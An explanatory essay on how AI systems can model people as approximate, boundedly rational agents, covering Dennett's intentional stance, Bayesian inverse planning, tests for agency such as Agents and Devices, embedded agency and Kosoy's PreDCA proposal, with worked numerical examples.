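# Modelling people as boundedly rational agents so that AI can cooperate with them

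## What does it mean to model a person as an approximate agent?

An AI that works with people needs a human model, which is a description of how people act. The most common kind treats a person as an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions that serve its goals, given its beliefs. A person is an approximate agent because this description is useful but imperfect. People forget things, run out of time and abandon plans they still believe in. Roboticists build human models so that a machine can hand over a plate or merge into traffic, and cognitive scientists build them to explain how people decide. Researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want) need them to work out what people want.

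A model of a person is usually a small part of an AI's world model, which represents the AI's surroundings and predicts what will happen. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, stresses that a world model needs to include only what helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. A capable AI probably has one even if nobody designed it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider could extract this model from the agent's choices. The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with a partial view, and to randomness. Neither result settles how the model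 represents people, since an AI could predict a person's every movement without representing her as wanting anything.

### Which agent is behind the input?

That gap matters when the AI is supposed to help. In 2019 Charlie Steiner, a writer on AI alignment, described how methods for learning what someone wants generally assume that an agent produced the observed behaviour. These methods include assistance games, in which a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. But the AI's input comes from the whole universe. The words on a screen depend on a person's choices, and also on her muscles, her employer, the keyboard and the coffee she drank. An AI that looks for "the agent" behind its input has to pick out some part of the universe, and nothing guarantees that this part will be one human being.

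Suppose Ana, who works for an insurance company, types a message asking the company's AI assistant to help her write to her manager about a raise. The AI could draw the boundary of the agent too tightly and model only her hand. A hand at a keyboard is a passable agent, since it reliably produces certain key presses and corrects its slips. But this agent's goal would be a finished sentence, so the helpful response would be autocomplete.

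The AI could also draw the boundary too widely and identify the company as the agent. The company does produce text through its employees, and it has goals of a sort, such as keeping costs down. But if the AI took the company to be the author of the request, it would serve the other side of the negotiation and might write Ana a weak letter.

The AI could also model Ana at the wrong level of detail. A model that represented her as a cloud of particles could predict each keystroke correctly and still leave out her desire for a raise. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) imagined Martians with this blind spot. They foresee a stockbroker's exact finger motions as he phones in an order, but miss that countless other motions would have placed the same order.

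No physical fact obviously settles where the boundary goes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nearly every agent admits many plausible boundaries. They repeat Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The choice matters because quantities such as an agent's best policy (its best rule for choosing actions) can change with the boundary. Their argument is purely philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. A proof is hardly necessary for Ana's purposes, because the hand and the company already need different kinds of help.

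### The strawberry

We can't fix this just by training the best possible world model and then adding a rule that one object in it is Ana, an agent with desires. Her desires have to be about something, and the rest of the model is still physics, or whatever else predicts best. Steiner's example is a strawberry that someone wants to eat. The model contains a lump of water, sugars and cell walls, and many ways for it to end up inside Ana, but the rule doesn't specify which of them count as eating. A tube into her stomach would move the right matter to the right place without her eating it.

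To Ana, a strawberry is something she knows how to buy, wash and eat. The psychologist James J. Gibson called such possibilities affordances. They depend on the person as well as the object, so a door affords more to an experienced burglar than to most people. An AI that models Ana as an agent therefore also needs to model the strawberry, the fridge and the shop in terms of what they let her do.

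Steiner requires the AI's model of the world to contain human-sized approximate agents, and requires the AI to use that same model when it plans with them. A model that describes only particles contains no one for the AI to cooperate with. If the AI has a good description of Ana's wishes but makes its plans using a separate model, the description doesn't help her.

This makes the human-centred model hard to train. The usual way to improve a model is to reward accurate prediction, but this one is supposed to differ from the AI's best predictor, and enough pressure toward accuracy would presumably erase the difference. Limits on memory or computation might force the AI to use a shortcut like beliefs and desires, but Steiner doubts it would be the one people use. People's psychological theories have changed over history, so more than one must work tolerably well.

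How much the two kinds of model differ in practice is partly an empirical question, and there is some evidence about simple choices. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) reviews a study by Peterson and colleagues of people's choices in more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. When trained on all the data, an unconstrained neural network predicted the choices better than every existing psychological theory. But a mixture of the classic theories did equally well, and needed much less data to perform well. So in this study, describing people's choices in human terms did not require giving up accuracy. Gambles are an easy case, however, because the data already described each option as prizes and probabilities, which is how a person would see it, so the models did not have to work out that description themselves.

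### How far the description stretches

Even a model of the right size fits only some situations. In *Humans aren't agents*, Steiner gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the furnace when its sensor reads below a set point. In an ordinary house, it behaves like an agent that wants the whole house at that temperature. If someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, it does nothing to clear them, as if it had only ever wanted the lower floor warm. A modeller can keep amending the description to cover more situations, but each amendment makes it more mechanical, until it describes voltages instead of wants.

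Steiner argues that people are like this too. In our ancestors' environment, a person behaves like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. When Doritos are available, the person is better described as wanting things that taste good. When heroin is also available, anatomy and chemistry predict the person's behaviour better than tastes do. On this view, no level of detail reveals the person's true wants.

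A reader objected under the post that someone who modelled people as complicated thermostats would never predict that one of them would write an essay about thermostats. Steiner replied that a model made of several psychological parts might reproduce all our talk of wanting, even if no single part stood for a want. The reader answered that anyone can predict that Kasparov will beat a random chess player, without being able to predict his moves, just by assuming that he wants to win and is good at it. Both points seem right. Describing a person as an agent lets us predict a lot with little computation, but only within a range of situations that the description itself doesn't specify. In a later essay, *Goodhart*, Steiner concludes that inferring preferences involves choosing a model of the person, and that the choice should draw on how people want to be modelled.

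### States, policies and Bayes' rule

Most formal work on human models uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard description of step-by-step choice. Suppose Ana walks into her kitchen. A state describes the situation at one moment, including where she is, what is in the fridge, and whether the bread is out. An action is something she can do, such as opening the fridge. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function scores states or actions, say 10 points for eating what she came for and minus 1 for every step. Usually a discount factor makes later points count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and planning is the search for a policy with a high expected total reward.

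The AI rarely sees the whole state, a condition called partial observability. A camera over the door shows Ana and the fridge, but not what is inside the fridge or what Ana wants. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the AI receives observations that depend on the state, and it uses a policy that bases each action on its past observations and actions.

Planning runs from a goal to actions. To run it backwards, from an action to a goal, researchers use Bayes' rule:

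$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal}) \, P(\text{goal})$$

The last term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The term before it comes from the human model. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* that an observer can estimate this term by imagining how the other person plans: the better an action serves a goal, the more likely someone with that goal is to take it.

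Say the AI considers two goals, strawberries and toast, and finds them equally likely. Someone who wants strawberries goes to the fridge first with probability 0.9. Someone who wants toast does so with probability 0.3, because the butter is in there. Ana opens the fridge. Multiplying each likelihood by one half gives 0.45 and 0.15, so the probability of strawberries rises to 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Then she takes out the butter, which has probability 0.05 if she wants strawberries and 0.6 if she wants toast. This raises the probability of toast to 0.8.

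These numbers rest on assumptions about what Ana knows. If she has no idea that there are strawberries in the fridge, her reaching for the bread is no sign that she prefers toast. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, work this out for a woman who wants coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through a building she does not realise is unlocked. She goes to the fast-food place, and a standard observer concludes that she likes it better. The remedy is to infer two things at once from her path $\zeta$, the reward function $R$ and the simplified transition function $\tilde{T}$ that she plans with:

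$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T}) \, P(R, \tilde{T})$$

Rane and colleagues tried this on simulated walkers in grid mazes, where some walkers did not know they could pass through certain squares. In the hard case, the walker's favourite goal lay behind such squares in two mazes out of three. The reward-only method assigned high probability to the wrong goal, while the joint method correctly inferred which goal the walker preferred. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% got the hard case right, compared with 98 or 99% in the three easier cases.

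The test is small, with a single concept that a walker either had or lacked and that the researchers had built into the method. It is also easier than the strawberry case, because the walker and the observer share a grid and disagree only about which moves it allows, whereas Ana and an AI with a particle model do not share a list of states. Researchers seem to have paid little attention to that wider gap. *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024) reviewed 46 recent conference papers and sorted what they modelled into the person's knowledge, reasoning ability and vocabulary, meaning the terms in which she thinks about the task. Vocabulary was modelled least often, in only a few papers.

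### Predicting, inferring and planning together

The kitchen probabilities are a tiny human model, and an AI can put them to more than one use. It can predict actions. Before Ana moves, the chance that she will open the fridge is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.6. It can also infer goals, and the same 0.6 turned up there as the denominator. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, write out both uses for a robot that watches whole paths $\xi$ and holds a belief $b(\theta)$ about the parameters $\theta$ of the person's reward function:

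$$p(\xi) = \int b(\theta)\, p(\xi \mid \theta)\, d\theta \qquad\qquad b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\, p(\xi \mid \theta)}{\int b(\bar\theta)\, p(\xi \mid \bar\theta)\, d\bar\theta}$$

The left formula predicts and the right one updates the belief. Ho and Griffiths call these two directions forward and inverse models, and consider the inverse model necessary for any system meant to assist or collaborate with people.

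Because $p(\xi \mid \theta)$ appears in both formulas, an error in it affects both. Bobu and colleagues found one in the popular Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but any action can occur. They showed people a map with one good route on the left and three similar ones on the right. The Boltzmann model, which counts each route as a separate option, predicted that 23% would go left. The actual figure was 41%, not far below the 47.5% who chose left when there was a single good route on each side. Only 37 people saw the larger set of routes, so the 41% is a rough estimate. Still, a robot that relied on the Boltzmann model would underestimate how often people go left, and would then infer too much when they did.

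Joint planning requires a richer human model, since the AI also acts and the person acts with some expectation of what it will do. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant for puzzles in which a player has to reach one of four gems, often behind locked doors. Suppose the player asks for the red key when several keys are red. The assistant's human model assumes that she has planned for both of them, follows her own half of the plan, and puts a few of its steps into words. The assistant uses her moves and words together to infer which gem she is after, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals that remain possible. It picks up the key she needs, whereas an assistant that took her request literally might bring any red one. This is feasible because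 the human model is fixed in advance, so the assistant has to solve a POMDP rather than a game between two reasoners, and such games are generally intractable.

An outside observer can treat the moves of both the player and the assistant as evidence about the player's goal. If the assistant does the same, it may take its own inaction as evidence that the player wants something that requires no help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore let the assistant learn from the player's actions but not its own, which it treated as interventions from outside the player's plan. Their assistant was more accurate and more helpful than GPT-4V, a multimodal model of the time, and than a version that inferred goals from actions alone. However, the set-up specified the possible goals and the identity of the player.

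How accurate a human model has to be also depends on the task. *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (Markkula and Dogar, 2022) compares two kitchen robots. The first made tea with a person and needed a good model of how quickly the person understood its movements, but a model of the person's arms would have made no difference. The second handed the person dishes from a rack, and a model of the person's arms was key to a smooth handover. Testing how well human models predict arm positions would therefore have been a fair guide to their usefulness for the second robot, but nearly useless for the first.

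## When is it reasonable to treat a physical system as an agent?

Describing Ana as an agent is useful, and Dennett thinks usefulness is the only kind of reason to call anything an agent, though it may seem a weak one. To him, treating something as an agent is one of several strategies, or stances, for predicting what it will do.

We can predict what an alarm clock will do from three stances. From the physical stance, we would find out what the clock is made of and apply the laws of physics. This should work for anything in principle, but it usually takes far too much calculation. From the design stance, we would assume that the clock does what its maker designed it to do, and predict that it will ring at the hour set on its dial. We wouldn't need to know whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction would fail if someone filled the clock with liquid helium. From the intentional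 stance, we would treat the clock as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This is unnecessary for a clock, but people routinely do it with each other.

### Dennett's procedure

Someone using the intentional stance decides to treat an object as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

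The default assumption is that a person believes the truths that matter to her, provided she has had the chance to learn them. Ana has probably noticed who approves raises at her company, but not how many of her colleagues wear glasses. This default leaves out forgetting and error, so each false belief needs its own explanation. Dennett points out that the explanation will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly think that a shop is open because he correctly believes that a friend told him so and that the friend is clever and honest.

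By default, we assume that a person wants survival, food, comfort, entertainment, procreation and freedom from pain, plus whatever they believe will lead to these. What people say allows far more specific guesses, since no one could tell from a diner's behaviour alone that he wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of white Burgundy. Speech can also make desires look more exact than they are, because people often have to name something specific to get anything.

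Dennett first assumes that a person believes everything that follows from her beliefs and never contradicts herself, then lowers this standard of rationality as the case requires. He doesn't say how to lower it, and he sets the problem of irrationality aside. This is a large gap for modelling people, since we often need to predict their errors.

Even so, the procedure can predict a lot from very little information. In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner answers the phone in her kitchen. Her side of the call makes it clear that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Dennett's Martians, who calculate everything from particles, could predict this only by working through every bend and near-collision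 on the way, so the eavesdropper's success would look like magic to them.

But the Martians can't avoid the intentional stance altogether. If one of them bets against the eavesdropper, he is treating her as someone who has beliefs about the car and wants to win. Dennett concludes that we can take the physical stance toward an intelligent being, but we also need the intentional stance if we want to learn what it knows. An AI would therefore still have this reason to treat people as agents even if it could predict them perfectly without doing so.

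### Real patterns

The intentional stance is too easy to apply. An electrician told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to ground and can be tricked into taking the second-best. We could even treat a lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We could then predict its behaviour perfectly, but only because we already knew it would stand still and chose the beliefs and desires to match. Dennett rejects treating the lectern as an agent because the stance adds no predictive power.

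Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes this idea more precise. He prints frames of 900 black or white dots, which show five black bars with some dots out of place. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer, as long as there aren't too many exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. As the noise increases, the list of exceptions grows until describing the bars no longer saves any bits, and then there is no pattern left.

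He thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do. His illustration is the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell turns on or off according to how many of its neighbours are on. That rule predicts every cell perfectly. But one could also build a working computer out of cells in the grid and program it to play chess. Someone who knew this could predict the grid by looking for White's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. This method is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less computation.

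The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. Dennett thought the brain probably does contain such structures in some form, but that beliefs could be real without them. To illustrate this, he made a second set of frames by loosely clustering dots around five positions, then using a simple procedure to sharpen the clusters into bars. The results look much like the earlier frames, although this process did not start from clean bars. Similarly, someone can behave as if she believed something without having a matching sentence in her head. When the pattern in her behaviour breaks down, as in self-deception, there may be no fact about exactly what she believes.

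### Will the stance keep working?

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay about agency and AI safety, adopts Dennett's view. It recommends asking how much sense it makes to consider a given AI system as an agent, rather than arguing about whether AI systems will "be agents". In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah mostly agreed, but argued that this view of agency can't support the usual case for AI risk, which rests on the prediction that an AI with the wrong goal will do something new, such as cause human extinction. If having a goal only means that the intentional stance has predicted the AI's behaviour so far, it is unclear why the stance should keep working in circumstances no one has observed. Shah thought the reason would have to come from something else, such as the AI's internal workings, trends across systems, or the kinds of solution that training tends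 to favour.

One reply was that we can require an intentional model to predict behaviour in new situations, not just fit past behaviour. Building such a model would take assumptions about the system's internal workings, but these would supplement Dennett's definition of an agent rather than replace it. Another reader wanted the definition itself to cover those internal workings, and gave the example of a metal ball that seems to move with a purpose because a magnet controls it. The disagreement is mostly about the word "agent". According to the essay, knowing the mechanism is the best guide to how a system will behave on new inputs, so neither side thinks that a good record of prediction is enough.

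Dennett distinguished an easy and a hard answer to why the intentional stance works. For people, the easy answer is that evolution designed us to believe and want what we ought to. The hard answer would explain how the brain does this, and Dennett admitted that nobody knew. The easy answer gives some reason to expect the stance to work on people in new situations, but presumably only if those situations resemble the ones that shaped us. The stance works less well in Charlie Steiner's example of heroin, which makes a person easier to predict from chemistry than from tastes.

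### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. It leaves out the design stance and compares two descriptions of a system. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent is a goal plus a planner that pursues it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, even when it reacts to the board without searching ahead, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

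The method averages over many possible devices and many possible agents. If $x$ stands for the inputs so far and $y$ for the outputs, the two averages are

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d \, d(y \mid x) \qquad\qquad M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_u w_u \, \pi_u(y \mid x)$$

Here $d$ is a device with prior weight $w_d$, and $\pi_u$ is the policy of a planner with goal $u$ and prior weight $w_u$. The planners are only approximately rational. Each one takes a best action with probability $1-\epsilon$, and the basic method averages over all values of $\epsilon$. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

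$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose an animal makes six moves around a wall to some food, with two possible squares at each move. The agent hypothesis has four equally likely goals. If the goal is to reach the food, each move has probability 0.9. The other three goals fit so badly that we can ignore them, so the probability of the path is 0.25 × 0.9⁶, or 0.133. The device hypothesis has only one device, which picks a square at random, so the probability of the path is 0.5⁶, or 0.016. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the animal is an agent is 0.133/(0.133 + 0.016), or about 0.89.

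The observer might also consider a second device, one that follows the wall and would make each observed move with probability 0.95. If the two devices are equally likely, the device hypothesis gives the path a probability of 0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.5⁶, or 0.375, and the probability that the animal is an agent falls to 0.26. The animal's path is the same as before, so this probability depends on which devices the observer considers.

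A well-chosen test could still help. Suppose we move the food behind the animal. A planner would probably turn back (probability 0.9), while a wall-follower would probably carry on (0.95). If the animal turns back, the probability that it is an agent rises to 0.84. This one move is more informative than the first six because the two hypotheses now predict different moves.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method by steering a triangle along various paths through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent model, the possible goals were the four balloons. In the device model, the triangle could react only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it, but this still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the method favoured the agent model by roughly 900 to 1. It still favoured the agent model when the triangle took 66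 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was hard to explain without a goal. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, the basic agent model did worse than the device model, but a version that allowed occasional changes of goal did far better than both.

The method classified both running in circles and turning at walls as the behaviour of a device. The second result is less informative than it looks, because the list of goals did not include avoiding walls. For a path of 100 random moves, the method assigned a probability of 0.92 to the device hypothesis. But both hypotheses predicted that path slightly worse than giving each direction a probability of one quarter would have. The method can only compare the two descriptions, so it will favour one even when both are poor.

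Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how much the observer can compute. Orseau and colleagues consider an ideal observer who weighs every computable device, favouring those with shorter programs. Some of these devices contain a planner, so anything that looks like an agent can also be described as a device with a program that is longer by only a limited amount. The agent hypothesis can therefore gain only a limited advantage, however long the observer watches. Penalising devices for computing time makes it harder to hide a planner in one. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything might then look like an agent, and the paper suggests handicapping that hypothesis to compensate. There seems to be no neutral way to set these penalties.

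### Looking at the mechanism

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask a different question. They assume that we already know exactly how the system works, and check whether we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs. The system is a machine whose internal state $m$ changes with each input and determines its output $\omega(m)$. An interpretation supplies a POMDP for the machine to solve and assigns each internal state a belief $\psi(m)$, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states of that problem. When an input changes the machine's state, the new belief has to be the one that Bayes' rule gives. The output also has to be the best action for the current belief:

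$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the POMDP.

One example uses a decision problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. A machine stores a number between 0 and 1, and outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. If the number is 0.5, the machine outputs action 2. If it then receives signal 1, a fixed formula changes the number to 0.648.

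We can interpret this arithmetic by supposing that the world is in one of two hidden conditions, A or B, and that the number is the machine's probability for A. In Sondik's problem, action 2 leads to A with probability 0.5 from A and 0.4 from B, so the probability of A changes from 0.5 to 0.45. Signal 1 has probability 0.9 in A and 0.4 in B, so after that signal Bayes' rule gives 0.405/(0.405 + 0.22) = 0.648. The formula always agrees with Bayes' rule, and the outputs are optimal for Sondik's rewards, so the machine counts as an agent that is solving his problem.

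The machine never receives those rewards, and nothing around it has to correspond to A or B. Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent, but not necessarily correct. This partly answers Shah's worry, because the interpretation holds for every input it treats as possible, including inputs nobody has tried. But we had to know the whole mechanism first, and we don't know the whole mechanism for people. The definition also requires exact Bayesian updating, so anyone who reasons approximately would fail it. Biehl and Virgo say they chose their assumptions for precision, not realism.

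### An interpretation for everything

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that a system's behaviour alone can rule out little. In the paper, a theorist knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs, but may know nothing about how it works inside. The theorist looks for a "teleo-environment", an imagined world that reacts to the system's actions and sometimes gives a success signal that the system can't see. The system behaves like an agent in that world if no other policy has a better chance of succeeding at least once. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, contains the proofs.

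Every system passes this test, because in a world where success is impossible, all policies are equally good and any behaviour is optimal. Deterministic systems also pass a stricter test, because for each one there is a world in which its policy is the only optimal one. To construct that world, the theorist supposes that any departure from what the system actually does makes success impossible. This is the same problem as the lectern, now proved as a theorem. McGregor and colleagues present the result as a challenge for methods that try to detect agents from behaviour, including the one in *Agents and Devices*.

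They have no measure of which interpretations are better, though they suspect that bounded rationality will help provide one. Simplicity might also help. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes judging a pattern by how hard it is to interpret the physical system as an instance of it, and argues that a short program should be able to do this when the fit is good. A similar test might exclude the contrived worlds, because the description of a world that penalizes every departure from a complicated policy has to include the whole policy.

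Their framework also shows how easy it is to misread a belief. Suppose Ana emails a form, is 90% sure it arrived, and sends it again anyway. The second email helps only if the first failed, so she acts exactly as if she were certain that it had. An observer who knew only that she sent the form twice might conclude that she expected the first email to fail. McGregor and colleagues prove that an optimal system always has an interpretation in which it updates its beliefs both on what it has observed and on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, which they call value-laden filtering. Another interpretation of the same system uses ordinary Bayesian updating but changes the imagined world so that success can occur only once.

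Limited memory causes a further problem. Suppose a driver has to leave the motorway at the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. He will leave too early if he always turns off and miss both exits if he never does. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. McGregor and colleagues analyse a version of this puzzle and find that the best policy has no interpretation that updates by value-laden filtering. A forgetful person may therefore do as well as she can without having beliefs that change in any orderly way.

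### Two readings of one person

All these approaches allow several interpretations of the same system. In the balloon experiments, the triangle's early moves fit several goals, so the method could not identify which balloon it was heading for until it had passed certain corridors. Biehl and Virgo's interpretations can vary because the hidden world is part of the interpretation. Doubling all of Sondik's rewards, for example, would leave the best actions unchanged. The teleo-environments allow even more interpretations, since the theorist can change the goal and the supposed surroundings together.

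In 1981 Dennett considered rival interpretations of people practically negligible, because people have so many connections to the world. A thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" about the temperature could easily be about something else. But if we gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, each addition would leave fewer other places where it could work. Dennett compared this to a coded message, which becomes less likely to have two unrelated solutions as it gets longer.

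Ten years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett took the possibility more seriously. He imagines that Brown and Jones each have an interpretation of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and both predict her behaviour well, but each makes some mistakes, which he puts down to noise. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown is right, that doesn't show he has the better interpretation, because Jones may have been right on other occasions when they disagreed. Dennett thinks the patterns that Brown and Jones see could be equally real, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

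An AI with two such models of Ella could not use their overall records to decide which one to trust that day. A detailed physical model might let the AI predict the outcome shortly beforehand, as Dennett concedes, but that prediction would not settle which account of her beliefs was true. McGregor's theorist has to consider every world that a system might believe it is in, whereas an AI can usually observe where a person is and what she has had the chance to learn. These observations exclude most of the contrived interpretations, though they may still leave several accounts of what she wants.

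## How could an AI find the people inside its model of the world?

The tests of agency described so far apply to a system that someone has already picked out. Orseau and colleagues knew which triangle to watch, and Biehl and Virgo started from a machine with known inputs and outputs. An AI that models Ana's kitchen in physical terms would itself have to discover that one of the things in the kitchen is Ana, and then decide which physical events count as her seeing or doing something.

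In 2022 the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a way for an AI to find the people in its model of the world, which she called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance). The AI works out which programs the physical world is running, counting a person's mind as a program. It measures how much each program behaves like an agent, and keeps the agents that helped bring the AI into being. Then it decides which of these is its user, infers what the user wants and helps the user get it. The proposal is still an outline, but several parts are precise enough to check.

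### Agents inside their environment

Most theories of rational choice assume a clear boundary between an agent and its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise without that boundary, using two imaginary characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in it. Emmy lives in the real world, is made of the same material as her environment, and has no fixed list of inputs and outputs. She is too small to contain an exact model of her surroundings, and her own choices are among the facts she is trying to predict.

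The decision processes in the first section treat everyone like Alexei. That works for a robot that hands over plates, because its designers have already decided what counts as a person's movement. But Ana is in Emmy's position, and an AI that models her as part of the physical world has no list of her inputs and outputs. Her input could be the light on her retina or a signal deeper in her brain, and it is unclear whether her silent thoughts count as actions.

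It is also hard to describe what Ana could have done instead. To judge how well she chooses, the AI has to compare her actual choice with the alternatives. If its model implies that she opens the fridge, then the probability that she leaves it shut is zero, and working out what would follow means dividing by zero. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would lead to. Suppose it proves that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing. It then takes the $5, which makes the statement true, because in logic any "if" statement with a false first half is true. Löb's theorem shows that an agent of this kind will find the proof, given enough time.

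Kosoy also objects that the hypotheses of an AI designed like Alexei have to predict its own observations, so they need more than the laws of physics. They also need "bridge rules" that translate particles into camera pixels. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, she gave Daniel Filan the example of someone throwing a towel over the camera. The AI might suspect that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black. That rule is short when written in terms of pixels, so an AI that favours simple hypotheses would take it seriously. But it is extremely complicated in terms of physics, because it gives one camera a special role in the laws of nature. Such an AI also takes its own existence for granted. It can't represent anything before its first observation, so it can't consider who built it.

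### Which programs is the world running?

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) to avoid separating the agent from its environment. The theory's hypotheses describe the universe from a bird's-eye view. The AI looks for places in that universe where its own program is running, and expects to see whatever inputs the program receives there. It can look for other programs, including people, in the same way.

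To find the people inside its model of the world, an AI needs a test of whether the world is running a given program. Each of its hypotheses describes the physical world, the outputs of programs, and how the two are related. The AI checks whether the physical world would be different if a program had a different output. For example, suppose a computer is testing whether a huge number is prime and will print the answer. If the answer were different, the ink on the paper would be different too, so the world is running the program.

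Kosoy and Appel call the mathematical version of this test the bridge transform. It takes a hypothesis and adds a record of which facts about programs show up in the physical world. Roughly, a fact belongs in the record if changing it without changing the physical world would contradict the hypothesis.

The answer can be a matter of degree. Let the program be Ana's decision about whether to turn on the kitchen light. If she decides to, the light is on with probability 0.9, since the bulb sometimes fails. If she decides not to, it is on with probability 0.2, since a flatmate may have left it on. For a program with two possible outputs, Kosoy and Appel proved that

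$$P(\text{program not running}) \le 1 - d_{TV}(\phi(0), \phi(1))$$

where $\phi(0)$ and $\phi(1)$ are the probabilities of physical outcomes given each output. The total variation distance $d_{TV}$ measures how much they differ, which in this case is 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. The probability that the world is running Ana's decision is therefore at least 0.7.

The test works only if the AI leaves the program's output open. If the AI is sure that 2 + 2 is 4, it has no other answer to imagine, and the test counts the sum as running everywhere. With an ordinary probability distribution over outputs, the bridge transform implies that almost every program is running. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of belief behind the transform, replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions and judges each plan by its worst case in the set. The AI then doesn't have to assign a particular probability to what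 Ana will decide, which also avoids the division by zero.

Kosoy and Appel also proved that if the test finds a program in one description of the world, it will still find that program in a more detailed description, such as one in terms of atoms instead of objects. So the particle model used by Dennett's Martians would still contain Ana, provided the Martians had related the model to the outputs of programs.

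### Skill in bits

Once the AI knows which programs are running, it has to find the agents among them. *Agents and Devices* compared a goal-based description of a system with a mechanical one. Kosoy instead measures how well a program pursues a utility function, compared with chance:

$$g(H \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\ulcorner H \urcorner, \pi) \ge U(\ulcorner H \urcorner, \pi_H)\,\big]$$

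Here $H$ is the program, $\pi_H$ is the policy it follows, and $\pi$ is a random policy drawn from a distribution $\xi$. $U(\ulcorner H \urcorner, \pi)$ is the expected utility if $H$ followed $\pi$. The program's code, $\ulcorner H \urcorner$, is an input to $U$ so that utility functions can depend on who has them, as "my happiness" does. If one random policy in 1,024 would do at least as well as $H$, then $g$ is 10 bits.

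Nobody tells the AI which utility function a person has, so it considers all of them and gives each one a weight:

$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[\,U(\ulcorner H \urcorner, \pi) \ge U(\ulcorner H \urcorner, \pi_H)\,\big]} = 2^{\,g(H \mid U) - K(U)}$$

$K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. A utility function gets a high weight if it is simple and the person is good at satisfying it.

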